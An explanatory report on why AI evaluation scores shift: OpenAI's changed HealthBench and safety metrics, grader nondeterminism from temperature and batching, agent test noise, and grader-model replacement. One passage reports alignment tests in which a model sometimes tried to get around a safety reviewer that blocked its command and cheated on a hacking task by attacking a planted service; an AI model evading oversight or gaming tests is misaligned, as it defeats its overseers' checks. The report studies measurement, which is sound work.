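| GPT-5.2 Instant | 47.6 | – | 51.5 | 2,145 |

Shorter answers, rather than a stricter grader, may explain most of GPT-5.4's loss of 6.9 points. Its answers had become 31% shorter, and longer answers have more chances to meet the criteria. OpenAI measured this effect by running several models at different verbosity settings, and now deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000. At that rate, the 1,036-character drop in GPT-5.4's answer length would account for about 6.2 of the 6.9 points, though this estimate is rough because the rate is an average over several models.

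Results on two variants of the test support this explanation. GPT-5.4's score fell from 40.1 to 30.3 on HealthBench Hard, where length matters more, but only from 96.6 to 96.4 on HealthBench Consensus, where length hardly matters.

Answer length explains almost none of GPT-5.2's 2.6-point loss, because its answers shrank by only 31 characters. Either something else in the new implementation lowered its score or the model itself had changed. Both Instant models gained points and GPT-5.1 Thinking's score barely changed, so no single correction would convert old HealthBench scores into new ones.

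OpenAI also did not explain why GPT-5.4's answers became shorter. It may have tested a newer release of the model, or the test conditions may have changed, through a different verbosity setting or different prompting in the new implementation.

OpenAI handled one important part of the transition well by recomputing the older models' scores. GPT-5.5's unadjusted 58.4 is 4.2 points below the 62.6 published for GPT-5.4 in March, but the recomputed scores show a gain of 2.7. OpenAI also prints the adjusted score, the unadjusted score and the mean length together, so readers can undo the adjustment. GPT-5.5's figures were unchanged in the GPT-6 Astra card in September.

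The length adjustment may be less reliable for very short answers. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model it added to the Astra card in September, averaged only 977 characters per answer on HealthBench, and the adjustment raised its score from 47.1 to 53.2. OpenAI cautions that such short answers fall below the range of lengths it used to work out the adjustment, so the correction is an extrapolation.

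### New categories and significance tests

In the May card, OpenAI merged its harassment category into hate to remove overlaps, and renamed violence "gore". It said the renaming did not change the evaluation. But gpt-5.1-instant scored 0.938 on violence in December and 0.844 on gore in May, and gpt-5.2-instant fell from 0.946 to 0.766. The test probably changed before the renaming, because the thinking models' violence scores had already dropped by April under the old name.

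On the merged category, gpt-5.1-instant scored 0.923, higher than its December scores of 0.897 on hate and 0.836 on harassment. gpt-5.2-instant's merged score was also higher than both of its old scores. Simply pooling the two sets of prompts would have put each model's new score between its two old ones. The scores could have risen above both if the duplicates that OpenAI removed were unusually hard prompts. Otherwise, the grader, the policy, the prompts or the models must have changed as well.

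The May card also began marking statistically significant changes from the previous production model with an asterisk, using an exact paired McNemar test. The test uses only the prompts on which the two models received different verdicts, and checks whether one model failed more of them than chance would explain. The drops in GPT-5.5 Instant's scores on gore (from 0.867 to 0.703) and sexual content (from 0.857 to 0.806) were significant.

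OpenAI calls changes that aren't statistically significant "comparable", which can mislead readers when the sets are small. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.943 on extremism, down from its predecessor's 1.000. If that set has 53 prompts, the model failed three that its predecessor passed. Three differences would all go in the same direction by chance one time in four, so the test could not have detected a real decline of that size. The test also assumes the grader's verdicts are correct, so a grader that wrongly flags one model's style of answer can produce a significant result.

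### Warnings and checks in the later cards

By August, OpenAI was explaining changes in scores more fully. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers that month's updates to GPT-5.6, already included the Astra card's warning against comparing results across cards. The warning fits the observed score changes far better than the older note about model versions and variation, but readers still can't tell from it whether the policies, graders or datasets changed, when, or in which categories.

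The August card also separates two releases of GPT-5.6 Sol by month, because the July release was still running in some products. OpenAI gives the August release a length-adjusted score of 54.0 on HealthBench Professional, a version of the test for clinical uses. In the Astra card, a model labelled only "gpt-5.6-sol" scored 60.5. The two scores may describe different releases or different amounts of reasoning, but readers can't tell because the second label has no month.

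OpenAI used one of its newer methods to estimate how often GPT-5.5 would break policy in ordinary use. It took real conversations with GPT-5.4, had GPT-5.5 write a new final answer to each, and graded the results automatically. To check the method, it also had GPT-5.4 write new answers to the same conversations. Since GPT-5.4 had written the originals too, any systematic difference between its two sets of answers must come from the method. OpenAI found such differences and warned that the estimates sometimes contain significant biases.

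The Astra card goes further than its predecessors in some places. It includes 95% confidence intervals for a fixed set of jailbreaks and a dated change log. When OpenAI updated five alignment tests on September 22, it reran older models and left the earlier results in the card.

One of these tests measures how often a coding agent tries to get around a safety reviewer that has blocked its command. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5% of runs on the first version and 7.3% on the second. In another test, an agent working on a very hard hacking problem can cheat by attacking a service planted in the test environment. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose from 55.4% on the first version to 59.6% on the second. Astra never attempted either behavior, so it did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both versions of both tests. OpenAI describes the new versions only as "slightly updated", so readers can't tell whether the prompts, the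 harness or the grader accounts for the higher rates.

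## How much scores vary when nothing is changed

In one of OpenAI's agent tests, the rate at which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a safety reviewer rose from 5% to 7.3% after a slight update to the test. The update may have caused the rise, but two runs of the old version might have differed by as much. To find out, someone has to run one version several times and see how much the rate varies.

### Repeatability, reproducibility and accuracy

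Repeatability is the agreement between repeated measurements made under the same conditions. JCGM's *repeatability condition of measurement*, an entry in the metrology vocabulary, requires the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location, with the repeats made within a short time. For a grader, this means sending it the same stored answers repeatedly with the same instructions and settings, preferably on the same day.

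Suppose someone steps on a bathroom scale three times in a minute and gets readings of 72.4, 72.5 and 72.4 kg. The scale is repeatable. If a neighbour's scale shows 70.1 kg, the measurement has poor reproducibility, which is agreement under changed conditions. If the person really weighs 70.0 kg, the first scale is also inaccurate, and taking more readings from it would not reveal the error.

*Repeatability/Reproducibility*, a page from the French engineering school AgroParisTech, describes an intermediate case in which the procedure and location stay the same over a long period, but operators, calibrations and instruments may change. A developer that runs its own test in March and again in June is usually in this position, even if nobody on the team has edited anything.

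Repeatability comes first because variation between identical runs can hide the effects of other changes. Let s be the standard deviation of repeat runs, roughly their typical distance from the average. Two single runs of the same version of an evaluation differ by more than about 2.8 × s only one time in twenty. If s is one percentage point, a two-point shift from a new grader or policy can't be distinguished from chance with one run of each version. Averaging n runs of each version lowers this threshold to 2.8 × s / √n, which is 0.9 points for ten runs.

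### Temperature and seeds

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score z for every possible token, and the software running the model turns these scores into probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ / T) / (sum of exp(zⱼ / T) over all tokens j)

Suppose that at temperature 1, a grader's verdict has a 55% probability of being "safe" and a 45% probability of being "unsafe". The software picks one at random with those probabilities, so about 9 of 20 identical runs would end in "unsafe". At temperature 0.5, the probabilities become 60% and 40%. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token, a method called greedy decoding. If "safe" has a probability of 99.9% at temperature 1, the verdict hardly ever changes at any of these settings.

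A seed is the starting number for the software's random-number generator. The same seed gives the same random draws, so even a run at temperature 1 can repeat if the probabilities are the same each time. But the probabilities may differ between runs. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls the randomness of sampling, but not differences that come from the arithmetic or the serving system.

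A grader's scores can vary much more at higher temperatures. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a grader scored the same 30 answers five times at each of three temperatures. The standard deviation of an answer's five scores averaged 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. But the average scores ranked the answers about equally well at all three temperatures. This kind of noise therefore harms a single score more than a ranking based on averages.

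### The aisev study

*Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) examined aisev, an open-source safety harness from the Japan AI Safety Institute. It called its grader without setting a temperature or a seed, so the provider applied its default temperature of 1.0. Items near the line between pass and fail then flipped across identical runs, with disagreement on a single item reaching about half of 20 runs.

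Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the variation in verdicts but didn't eliminate it. Tamba made 690 calls across two providers, three model tiers and five sampling configurations. One or two of seven borderline items still received different verdicts, even with a setting that restricted sampling to the most probable token.

This partial remedy isn't available for some newer models. Tamba notes that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer support the temperature setting. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many developers' models, says in its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* that Opus 4.7 ignores the setting. A harness could therefore log "temperature 0" even though the setting had no effect.

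Seven items are too few to estimate how common such flips are. Two flips in seven items is consistent with a true share anywhere from about 4% to 71% of borderline items. The result also doesn't carry over to clear refusals, which make up most of many safety tests.

The effect on a whole score depends on how many of its answers are borderline. In the earlier example, the policy doesn't settle 30 of the 1,000 answers. If the grader's verdict on each of the 30 is a coin toss, the number of violations has a standard deviation of √(30 × 0.25), or 2.7 answers, which is less than 0.3 percentage points. In a category with 53 prompts, the apparent size of OpenAI's extremism set, five such answers would give a standard deviation of 2.1 points.

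In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) also found that a minority of items cause most of the instability. Two OpenAI models each compared 29 pairs of answers 50 times at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority for that pair. All the verdicts agreed for about a third of the pairs, but for 28% of pairs, more than a fifth of the verdicts went against the majority. These rates probably overstate the randomness in ordinary grading, because Yagubyan chose pairs of answers that were similar in quality. The order of the two answers was also shuffled between trials, so some of the flips may come from a preference for one position.

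### Why answers differ at temperature 0

Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

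An evaluation team can send the same request twice and get different answers, mainly because of batching. A server processes requests from many users together, and the number in a batch depends on how much traffic other users are sending. The software divides up its sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the rounding. Another common explanation is that a graphics processor (GPU) works on many sums in parallel and finishes them in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab found this explanation inadequate, since the same matrix multiplication on the same data gave identical results 1,000 times in a row.

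*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that these tiny rounding differences can change the chosen token only when the two highest scores are almost tied. But a long answer has many places where this can happen, and one changed token alters everything that follows. Thinking Machines Lab asked a Qwen3 model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

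A grader that reasons before giving a verdict can also score the same response differently when nothing has changed. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that this problem is especially pronounced in reasoning models, where small rounding differences early on can lead to different chains of thought. A grader that writes only one word has fewer opportunities to diverge, but it may judge less carefully.

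Teams that run their own grader can remove this variation. Thinking Machines Lab used software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, and all 1,000 of its answers were identical. In a separate speed test, an early version of the method took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports similar results for SGLang, a program for running language models. In its hardest test, 50 trials gave up to 18 different outputs in normal mode and one in deterministic mode. Teams that rent a grader can use such a mode only if the provider offers it.

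Thinking Machines Lab cautions that another GPU or software version may produce different values. A grader's scores may therefore be perfectly repeatable on a team's own machine but not reproducible on other machines.

### Agents and their test environments

An agent takes many steps, so small differences between runs have more chances to grow. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested 12 combinations of model, agent software and temperature on the 500 programming tasks in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, with ten identical runs of each combination. Depending on the combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Automated software tests decided whether each task succeeded, so none of this spread came from a language-model grader.

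Setting the temperature to 0 didn't make these agents' scores steadier, and some combinations still had standard deviations above 1.5 points. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two single runs need to differ by about 4.2 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol's rise from 5% to 7.3% would fall well short of that, though rates near 5% usually vary less than the rates of 16% to 64% in this study.

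Setting the temperature to 0 to get steadier results can also make a test measure behavior that differs from what users see. With the same agent software, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 but only 20.4% at temperature 0.

The total score can stay nearly the same even when many individual results change. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web-programming agents, includes two runs at temperature 0 whose setups were identical up to the end of each first attempt. Of 980 tasks, 113 passed in one run and failed in the other. If each flip is equally likely to go either way, most of them cancel out, and the total typically changes by about 11 tasks, or 1.1 percentage points. Scores on small subsets can vary more because there are fewer flips to cancel out. In a similar pair of runs with another model, the success rate on one project fell from 60% to 25%.

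The computers that host a test also affect its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks. Anthropic kept the model, harness and tasks the same and varied only the computing resources, such as memory, available to each task. Success rates were 6 percentage points higher with no resource limits than with strict enforcement of the recommended amounts.

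Under strict resource limits, infrastructure errors ended 5.8% of tasks, often because a brief spike in memory use made the system shut the task down. Allowing three times the recommended resources cut these errors to 2.1% without significantly changing the success rate, since most of the affected tasks would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the extra resources made the test easier by letting agents use approaches that had been impossible before, such as installing large software packages.

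The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory made a difference of 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends being sceptical of gaps below 3 points on agent leaderboards unless the evaluators have documented and matched their set-ups. It also noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because of traffic on its servers, but it hasn't measured this effect.

Runs with different memory limits don't strictly meet the conditions for repeatability, but evaluators often don't record these limits, so they may believe they have changed nothing. The Terminal-Bench team used Anthropic's method to set new limits in version 4.0, and gave the release a new major version number because the change requires fresh runs.

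Poor infrastructure could make a model look safer than it is. If a task crashes before the agent reaches the forbidden step, a harness that counts only violations will treat the run as safe. Leaving out failed tasks can also distort the score. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for o3 and o4-mini because of infrastructure difficulties, according to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*. A model that solved 70% of those 477 could have scored anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4% on the full set.

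### What repeated grading can fix

An evaluator can grade each answer several times and take the majority verdict. Suppose a test includes 1,000 acceptable answers, and a grader makes two kinds of mistake. It has a 20% chance of flagging each of 100 borderline answers. It also misreads the policy on translations, as OpenAI's grader did with GPT-5.5, and has a 95% chance of flagging each of 40 permitted translations. It passes all the others. The table shows the expected number of false alarms, assuming the votes on any one answer are independent.

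| Votes per answer | Borderline answers flagged | Translations flagged | Total | Standard deviation of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 38 | 58 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 6 | 40 | 46 | 2.3 |
| 11 | 1 | 40 | 41 | 1.1 |

Taking the majority of eleven votes removes nearly all the random false alarms and makes the total much steadier. It doesn't help with the translations, where the majority is wrong almost every time. The false-alarm rate is still 4.1%, and an evaluator who looked only at the shrinking spread would become more confident in that rate.

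The number of votes is therefore part of the evaluation version. Moving from one vote to eleven cuts the false-alarm rate by 1.7 points, even though the model and grader stay the same. To keep scores comparable with older single-vote results, an evaluator can average the eleven verdicts instead of taking the majority. This keeps the expected total at 58 and lowers the standard deviation of the total to 1.3.

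Yagubyan found that it took 11 votes on average for the majority to match the 50-vote majority with 95% probability, and 15 votes for the least stable pairs. A match shows that the verdict is stable, but it can still be wrong.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 graders at temperature 0 and found that some were consistently biased. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored above 0.95 for self-agreement on repeated comparisons. But Qwen 3 8B favoured one of the two positions in about 69% of comparisons. Each pair appeared in both orders, so an unbiased grader would have favoured each position 50% of the time. Repeating the comparisons in only one order would not have exposed this bias.

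Wording can bias safety graders too. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested 11 graders and found that apologetic or verbose phrasing can distort the graders' verdicts on which source of answers is safer. If a grader favours apologies, a model that apologises often will benefit each time that grader votes.

Yang and colleagues found that extra votes can add little accuracy. On a set of deliberately misleading comparisons, the small model Qwen3-1.7B was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. The errors of the Qwen3 graders had correlations between 0.944 and 0.972, where 1 would mean that repeated votes are always wrong on the same comparisons. If votes have correlation ρ, n of them are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes. At a correlation of 0.95, five votes count as 1.04 independent votes. Graders from the developer MiniMax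 had a lower correlation, about 0.7, but five of their votes would still count as only about 1.3.

Regrading stored answers also misses variation in the target model. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested four models on 876 harmful prompts. For one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, the rate at which decisions to refuse or comply flipped rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1, though the grader may have caused some of the flips. An evaluator who can make ten grader calls per prompt usually learns more about the model's violation rate by grading ten fresh answers once each than by grading one answer ten times, because this averages over the model's randomness as well as the grader's.

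## What happens when the grader model is replaced

An evaluation team that rents its grader from a model provider eventually has to replace it, because providers keep releasing new versions and retiring old ones. Anthropic released five versions of Claude Opus between February and September 2026 (Guo, *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, 2026). The provider cut off access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the essay-grading study in Sunkavalli's *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026). When a team switches models, it usually keeps the old grader's prompt and pass mark.

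Most research on replacing grader models concerns those that grade research proposals, essays or pairs of chatbot answers. Few researchers have replaced a safety grader and compared the old and new graders' verdicts on the same harmful answers. The studies of other tasks show what can go wrong, but the effects on safety scores may be larger or smaller.

### Origin, order and resolution

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, model a grader's score for an item as

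score = g(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b)

Each z is the grader's assessment of the item on one criterion, such as soundness or novelty, and each w is that criterion's weight. The offset b raises or lowers every total by the same amount, and g is an increasing function that turns the total into a score. A new version of the grader can change any of these. A new offset moves the origin of the scale, and new weights can change the order of the items. If g becomes nearly flat, the grader loses resolution, the ability to give different scores to different items.

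Suppose a grader scores answers for safety from 0 to 10 on two criteria: how little usable detail an answer contains and how cautious its tone is. The old grader weights the two equally, and answers pass if they score at least 5.5. The last three columns each show a possible replacement.

| Answer | Lack of detail | Caution | Old grader | Offset lower by 1 | Weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Nearly flat g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
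| P | 8 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 7.2 | 7 |
| Q | 4 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 4.8 | 7 |
| R | 5 | 9 | 7 | 6 | 5.8 | 7 |
| S | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2.4 | 7 |
| Share passing | | | 75% | 25% | 50% | 100% |

Recalibration means finding a rule that converts one grader version's scores into the other's. If the only change is that the new grader scores everything one point lower, adding one point to every new score recovers the old scores exactly.

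No such rule exists for the new weights. The old grader gave P and Q the same score, 6, and the new one gives them 7.2 and 4.8. A single rule can't convert a 6 into both. Adding 0.45 points to every new score would restore the old average, but P would still rank above R, reversing their old order. Zhang and Yang prove more generally that, if the items vary enough, a single order-preserving rule can convert all the scores only when the new weights are proportional to the old ones.

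When g is nearly flat, a score of 7 from the new grader could correspond to an old score of 3, 6 or 7. The new score doesn't contain the information needed to distinguish these, so recalibration can't recover the old score.

### Three replacements on the same proposals

Zhang and Yang tested this model on 348 research proposals from machine-learning conference submissions. Human reviewers had scored the proposals for soundness and identified their flaws. The graders were three pairs of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download: Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, Gemma 3 and 4, and Mistral-Small 3.1 and 3.2. Using fixed files ruled out unannounced changes by a provider. Zhang and Yang preregistered the study, fixing the prompts, code and planned analyses for each stage before generating any of that stage's scores.

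The table shows results for the wider pool of proposals, excluding 48 used as a fixed test set. Shifts are in standard deviations (SD) of the scores, and a plus sign means the new version was stricter. The rank correlation, Kendall's tau, is 1 if two sets of scores put the proposals in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| | Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | Gemma 3 → 4 | Mistral-Small 3.1 → 3.2 |
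|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift | −0.33 SD | +0.11 SD | −0.45 SD |
| Rank correlation between versions | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Rank correlation between reruns (old, new) | 0.70, 0.68 | 0.70, 0.82 | 0.34, 0.76 |
| Change in top 30% between versions | 37% | 39% | 59% |
| Change in top 30% between reruns (old, new) | 24%, 29% | 24%, 11% | 38%, 3% |

Qwen's scores came closest to shifting by a constant amount. The new version was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation, both on the pool and on the fixed test set. A linear conversion of the old scores could correct the average, but even when fitted to the whole pool, it removed less than 8% of the variation in how far individual proposals' scores had moved.

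Gemma's small average shift combined large shifts in opposite directions. Gemma 4 was stricter than the previous version by 0.80 SD on the third of proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest, and more lenient by 0.43 SD on the third they had rated highest. This was probably an improvement, because of the six graders, Gemma 4 ranked the proposals most like the human reviewers did. Switching to a better grader can therefore still make old scores unusable for comparison.

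Mistral-Small 3.2 lost resolution and gave 93% of the proposals the same score. The software was working. Zhang and Yang checked 252 outputs and found a readable score in every one, and the model had written reasons specific to each proposal. When they asked it only to list defects, it listed more for flawed proposals than for sound ones, which its predecessor had not done. The model failed at the last step, turning its reasons into a score, so a spot check of the written reasons would probably have missed the problem. In a safety test, a grader that rated almost every response "safe" in this way would give every target model a nearly perfect score.

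Some of the change in the top 30% would have happened without replacing the grader, because the graders ran at temperature 0.6 and their scores varied between runs. When Zhang and Yang rescored the pool with the same grader version, up to 38% of the selection changed. They estimate that replacing the grader added 12 percentage points to the change for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

Those estimates imply total changes of about 38%, 52% and 34%, but the figures for Gemma and Mistral differ from those in the table. Tied scores may partly explain this. For Mistral, 86% of pairs were tied, so the tie-breaking rule largely decided which proposals were selected. The rank correlations are firmer evidence, because in all three cases the two versions agreed less with each other than either did with itself.

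Zhang and Yang also tested whether greater subject knowledge in the new versions explained the gap. They gave both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same list of facts about each proposal. This narrowed the gap by only 0.06 SD on average, and lists of irrelevant facts narrowed it by at least as much.

### An audit before the switch

Each failure needs a different response, so Zhang and Yang propose a short audit before a new grader scores anything important. It takes about 200 grader calls on a fixed set of items, some known to be sound and others known to be flawed. The team asks three questions in order.

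| Question | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Has the resolution collapsed? | More than half of the items get the same score, or sound and flawed items differ by less than 0.30 SD on average | Withhold the new grader |
| Has the order changed? | The rank correlation between versions is below that of either version with itself | Rescore everything, or keep the old grader |
| Has the origin moved? | The versions disagree on more than 10% of accept-or-reject decisions | Recalibrate on the fixed set |

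Zhang and Yang set these thresholds after seeing much of their data, so the three open-weight pairs can't validate them. For an independent test, they fixed the collapse and disagreement thresholds before replacing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5. The new version graded the 48 fixed proposals 0.45 SD more strictly but still clearly separated sound proposals from flawed ones. The two versions disagreed on 12.5% of decisions, so the audit's recommendation was to recalibrate.

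Zhang and Yang then scored 220 more proposals with both versions. The shift was 0.73 SD, larger than expected from the audit, and the versions disagreed on 33% of decisions. Recalibration cut the disagreement to 19%. It could not change which proposals were in the top 30%, because it preserves their order.

This supports the audit's warning, but the recommended action is less convincing. In the GPT test, the team skipped the question of whether the two versions rank items in the same order. On the 48 proposals, single runs of the two versions had a rank correlation of 0.85, while repeat runs of one version had 0.89 and 0.92. Under the audit's rule, the team should have rescored everything instead of recalibrating. The same is true of Qwen, the clearest case of a change of origin. Evaluators who ask the questions in sequence may seldom reach recalibration.

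The audit's recommendation can also change with only a few decisions when a result is close to a threshold. The 12.5% disagreement was six decisions out of 48 proposals, and with two fewer disagreements the audit would have recommended nothing. Zhang and Yang advise checking such close results on a larger sample. They found that about 24 items were usually enough for graders that were working properly, provided the set included both sound and flawed items.

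An audit of a grader on one kind of material is weak evidence of how it will grade another. When the same open-weight models graded 48 pieces of computer code, Qwen's leniency almost disappeared. Mistral-Small 3.2 was much more lenient than its predecessor, but it used the whole scale and still distinguished correct code from faulty code. A team that grades harmful answers therefore needs to audit its grader on a fixed set of harmful and acceptable answers with trusted labels.

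### Upgrades and accuracy

A team might accept a break in its scores if the new grader were sure to be more accurate. Yang and colleagues, who showed how little extra votes can add, also compared two ways of upgrading a grader. They tested larger Qwen3 models, from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and four successive releases of MiniMax M2. The graders chose the better of two answers in three datasets and labelled single answers in a fourth.

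Among the Qwen3 models, only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters brought a clear gain, and only on two of the four datasets. On the deliberately misleading comparisons, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 61.7%. On another dataset, the largest Qwen3 model was slightly less accurate than the smallest (76.9% against 77.9%). No MiniMax release was detectably better than the one before it.

Equal accuracy doesn't make two graders interchangeable. If each gets 80% of pass-or-fail verdicts right but they err on different items, they disagree on 40% of all items. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) counted the correct ratings lost when one grader model replaced another. Their graders rated how well a passage answers a search query on a scale from 0 to 3, and they used human labels as the standard.

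Replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini under the same prompt cut exact agreement with the human labels from 55.8% to 35.6% on one dataset. Across both datasets, the older grader was right and the newer one wrong on 28% of items, while the reverse was true on only about 7%. (The paper describes the 28% as a share of the older grader's correct verdicts, but losing 28% of those could not have lowered agreement by 20 points.) Between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, which were released close together, the older grader was right and the newer one wrong on only 2.3% of items.

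The prompt made a large difference. When the prompt had the grader work through a list of questions about each passage, the same move to GPT-5 Mini raised agreement from 39.0% to 45.1%. A prompt tuned to the old grader may work poorly with the new one, and a better prompt might recover some of the loss.

### Are newer graders stricter?

New versions of a grader model are not reliably harsher than the last, although many people who use language models as graders expect them to be. Readers therefore can't rely on that expectation to guess which way a new grader moved a score.

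Sunkavalli tested whether new model versions grade more strictly or more leniently, using 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which is scored from 0 to 1,000. Each of twelve models scored every essay three times. All five version changes in the study shifted the average score by more than chance would explain. Three made the grader stricter and two made it more lenient. Within one product line, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 45 points more lenient than Sonnet 4, but Sonnet 4.6 was 133 points stricter than Sonnet 4.5.

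The common practice of checking a grader's correlation with human scores would have missed most of the differences in strictness among the twelve models. Their correlations were all between 0.47 and 0.56, although the most lenient and the strictest model were 219 points apart on average. Correlation ignores a constant offset, so a grader can be far too strict and still correlate well.

The essay results also confirm that recalibration has limits. Adjusting each model by its average error on 100 human-scored essays reduced the typical error on other essays from 191 points to 160. With a pass mark of 600, the strictest of the cheap models at first wrongly failed 56% of all essays. After the adjustment, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so about a quarter of its decisions still differed from the human ones.

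Guo's study of peer review offers the best evidence that newer graders are stricter. Claude Opus 4.6 rated 62% of 183 randomly drawn conference submissions on the accept side, while Opus 5.5 rated only 10% that way. On 60 submissions, the share fell from 68% with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 15% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen. No submission moved from reject to accept in either comparison. When Guo regraded a sample of 24 papers with the same grader version, at most five changed sides.

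Telling the graders that about 30% of submissions are accepted did not help. Opus 4.6 then accepted 92% of a smaller sample, and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. The ranking of submissions changed less than the acceptance rate did. On another 57 submissions, the two versions' rankings correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.87 and 0.94 for repeat runs of the same version.

To find out where the strictness came from, Guo removed the scores from each version's critiques and had both versions rate the critiques alone. For Opus, using the newer critiques lowered the share of accepted papers by 35 percentage points, and the drop was the same when a third model rated them. Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. A model that checked these weaknesses against the papers found support for 83% of those from Opus 5.5 and 87% of those from Opus 4.6. Opus 5.5 evidently raised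 more faults, so more papers fell below a fixed cutoff.

Being stricter did not make the grader more accurate, however. In the comparison on 57 submissions, human reviewers put about 30% of their ratings on the accept side, compared with 58% for Opus 4.6 and 14% for Opus 5.5.

The table brings together the version changes in these three studies.

| Replacement | Source | New version |
|---|---|---|
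| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | Zhang and Yang | More lenient by 0.33 SD |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | Zhang and Yang | No clear average shift |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 → 3.2 | Zhang and Yang | More lenient on average, with a collapsed scale |
| GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.5 | Zhang and Yang | Stricter by 0.73 SD |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash → V4 Pro | Zhang and Yang | More lenient by 0.42 SD |
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | Sunkavalli | More lenient by 45 points |
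| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | Sunkavalli | Stricter by 133 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | Sunkavalli | Stricter by 19 points |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | Sunkavalli | More lenient by 125 points |
| Llama 3.3 → Llama 4 | Sunkavalli | Stricter by 71 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 → 5.5 | Guo | Stricter, from 62% accepted to 10% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash → Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Guo | Stricter, from 68% accepted to 15% |

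Six of the twelve replacements made the grader stricter, five made it more lenient and one had no clear effect. This is not a random sample, and the DeepSeek pair compares a cheaper model with a more capable one, not an older release with a newer one. But it is enough to reject the general rule that newer graders are stricter. That belief may come from recent experience with GPT, Opus and Gemini, whose newer versions were all stricter on research papers and proposals. But five successive versions of Opus accepted 82%, 46%, 54%, 17% and 12% of Guo's main sample, so the third version was more lenient than the second.

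### Other providers and panels of graders

Switching to another provider's model tends to change scores more than moving to a new version of the same one. When Zhang and Yang substituted models from different families for each other, between 40% and 77% of the top-30% selection changed. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han (2026) had five graders from three providers judge 4,000 comparisons between nine chatbots, for which human votes already existed. The rank correlation between each grader's ranking of the chatbots and the human ranking ranged from 0.17 to 0.89.

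A panel of different graders can reduce the effect of replacing one of them. Suppose three graders decide by majority, and two of them agree on 92% of answers. Replacing the third can change the panel's verdict on at most the remaining 8%. Repeated votes by one model don't offer this protection, because replacing the model replaces every vote.

The accuracy a panel adds depends on whether its members make the same mistakes. If three graders are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 89.6% of the time. If they always err on the same answers, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single grader.

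Repeated votes by one model are close to the second case, as the high error correlations of the Qwen3 and MiniMax graders showed. When Yang and colleagues assumed independent errors, their predictions of such panels' accuracy were typically off by 7.8 percentage points on one dataset and 9.3 on another. Allowing for the correlation reduced the typical prediction error to less than one point.

Panels that mixed models from different families also did worse than they would have if their members' errors were independent. The members all received the same prompt, and different models may misread an instruction in the same way. Agreement within a panel is therefore weaker evidence of a correct verdict than it appears, and it gives little warning when a replacement model shares the other members' errors.

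Han's results suggest a more modest use for a second grader. When two cheap graders from different providers agreed on a conclusion, it matched the human conclusion more often than a single grader's did. But the gain came from filtering out one poor grader's mistakes, and pairs that included that grader agreed on a conclusion in only 35% of comparisons.

### Replacing a safety grader

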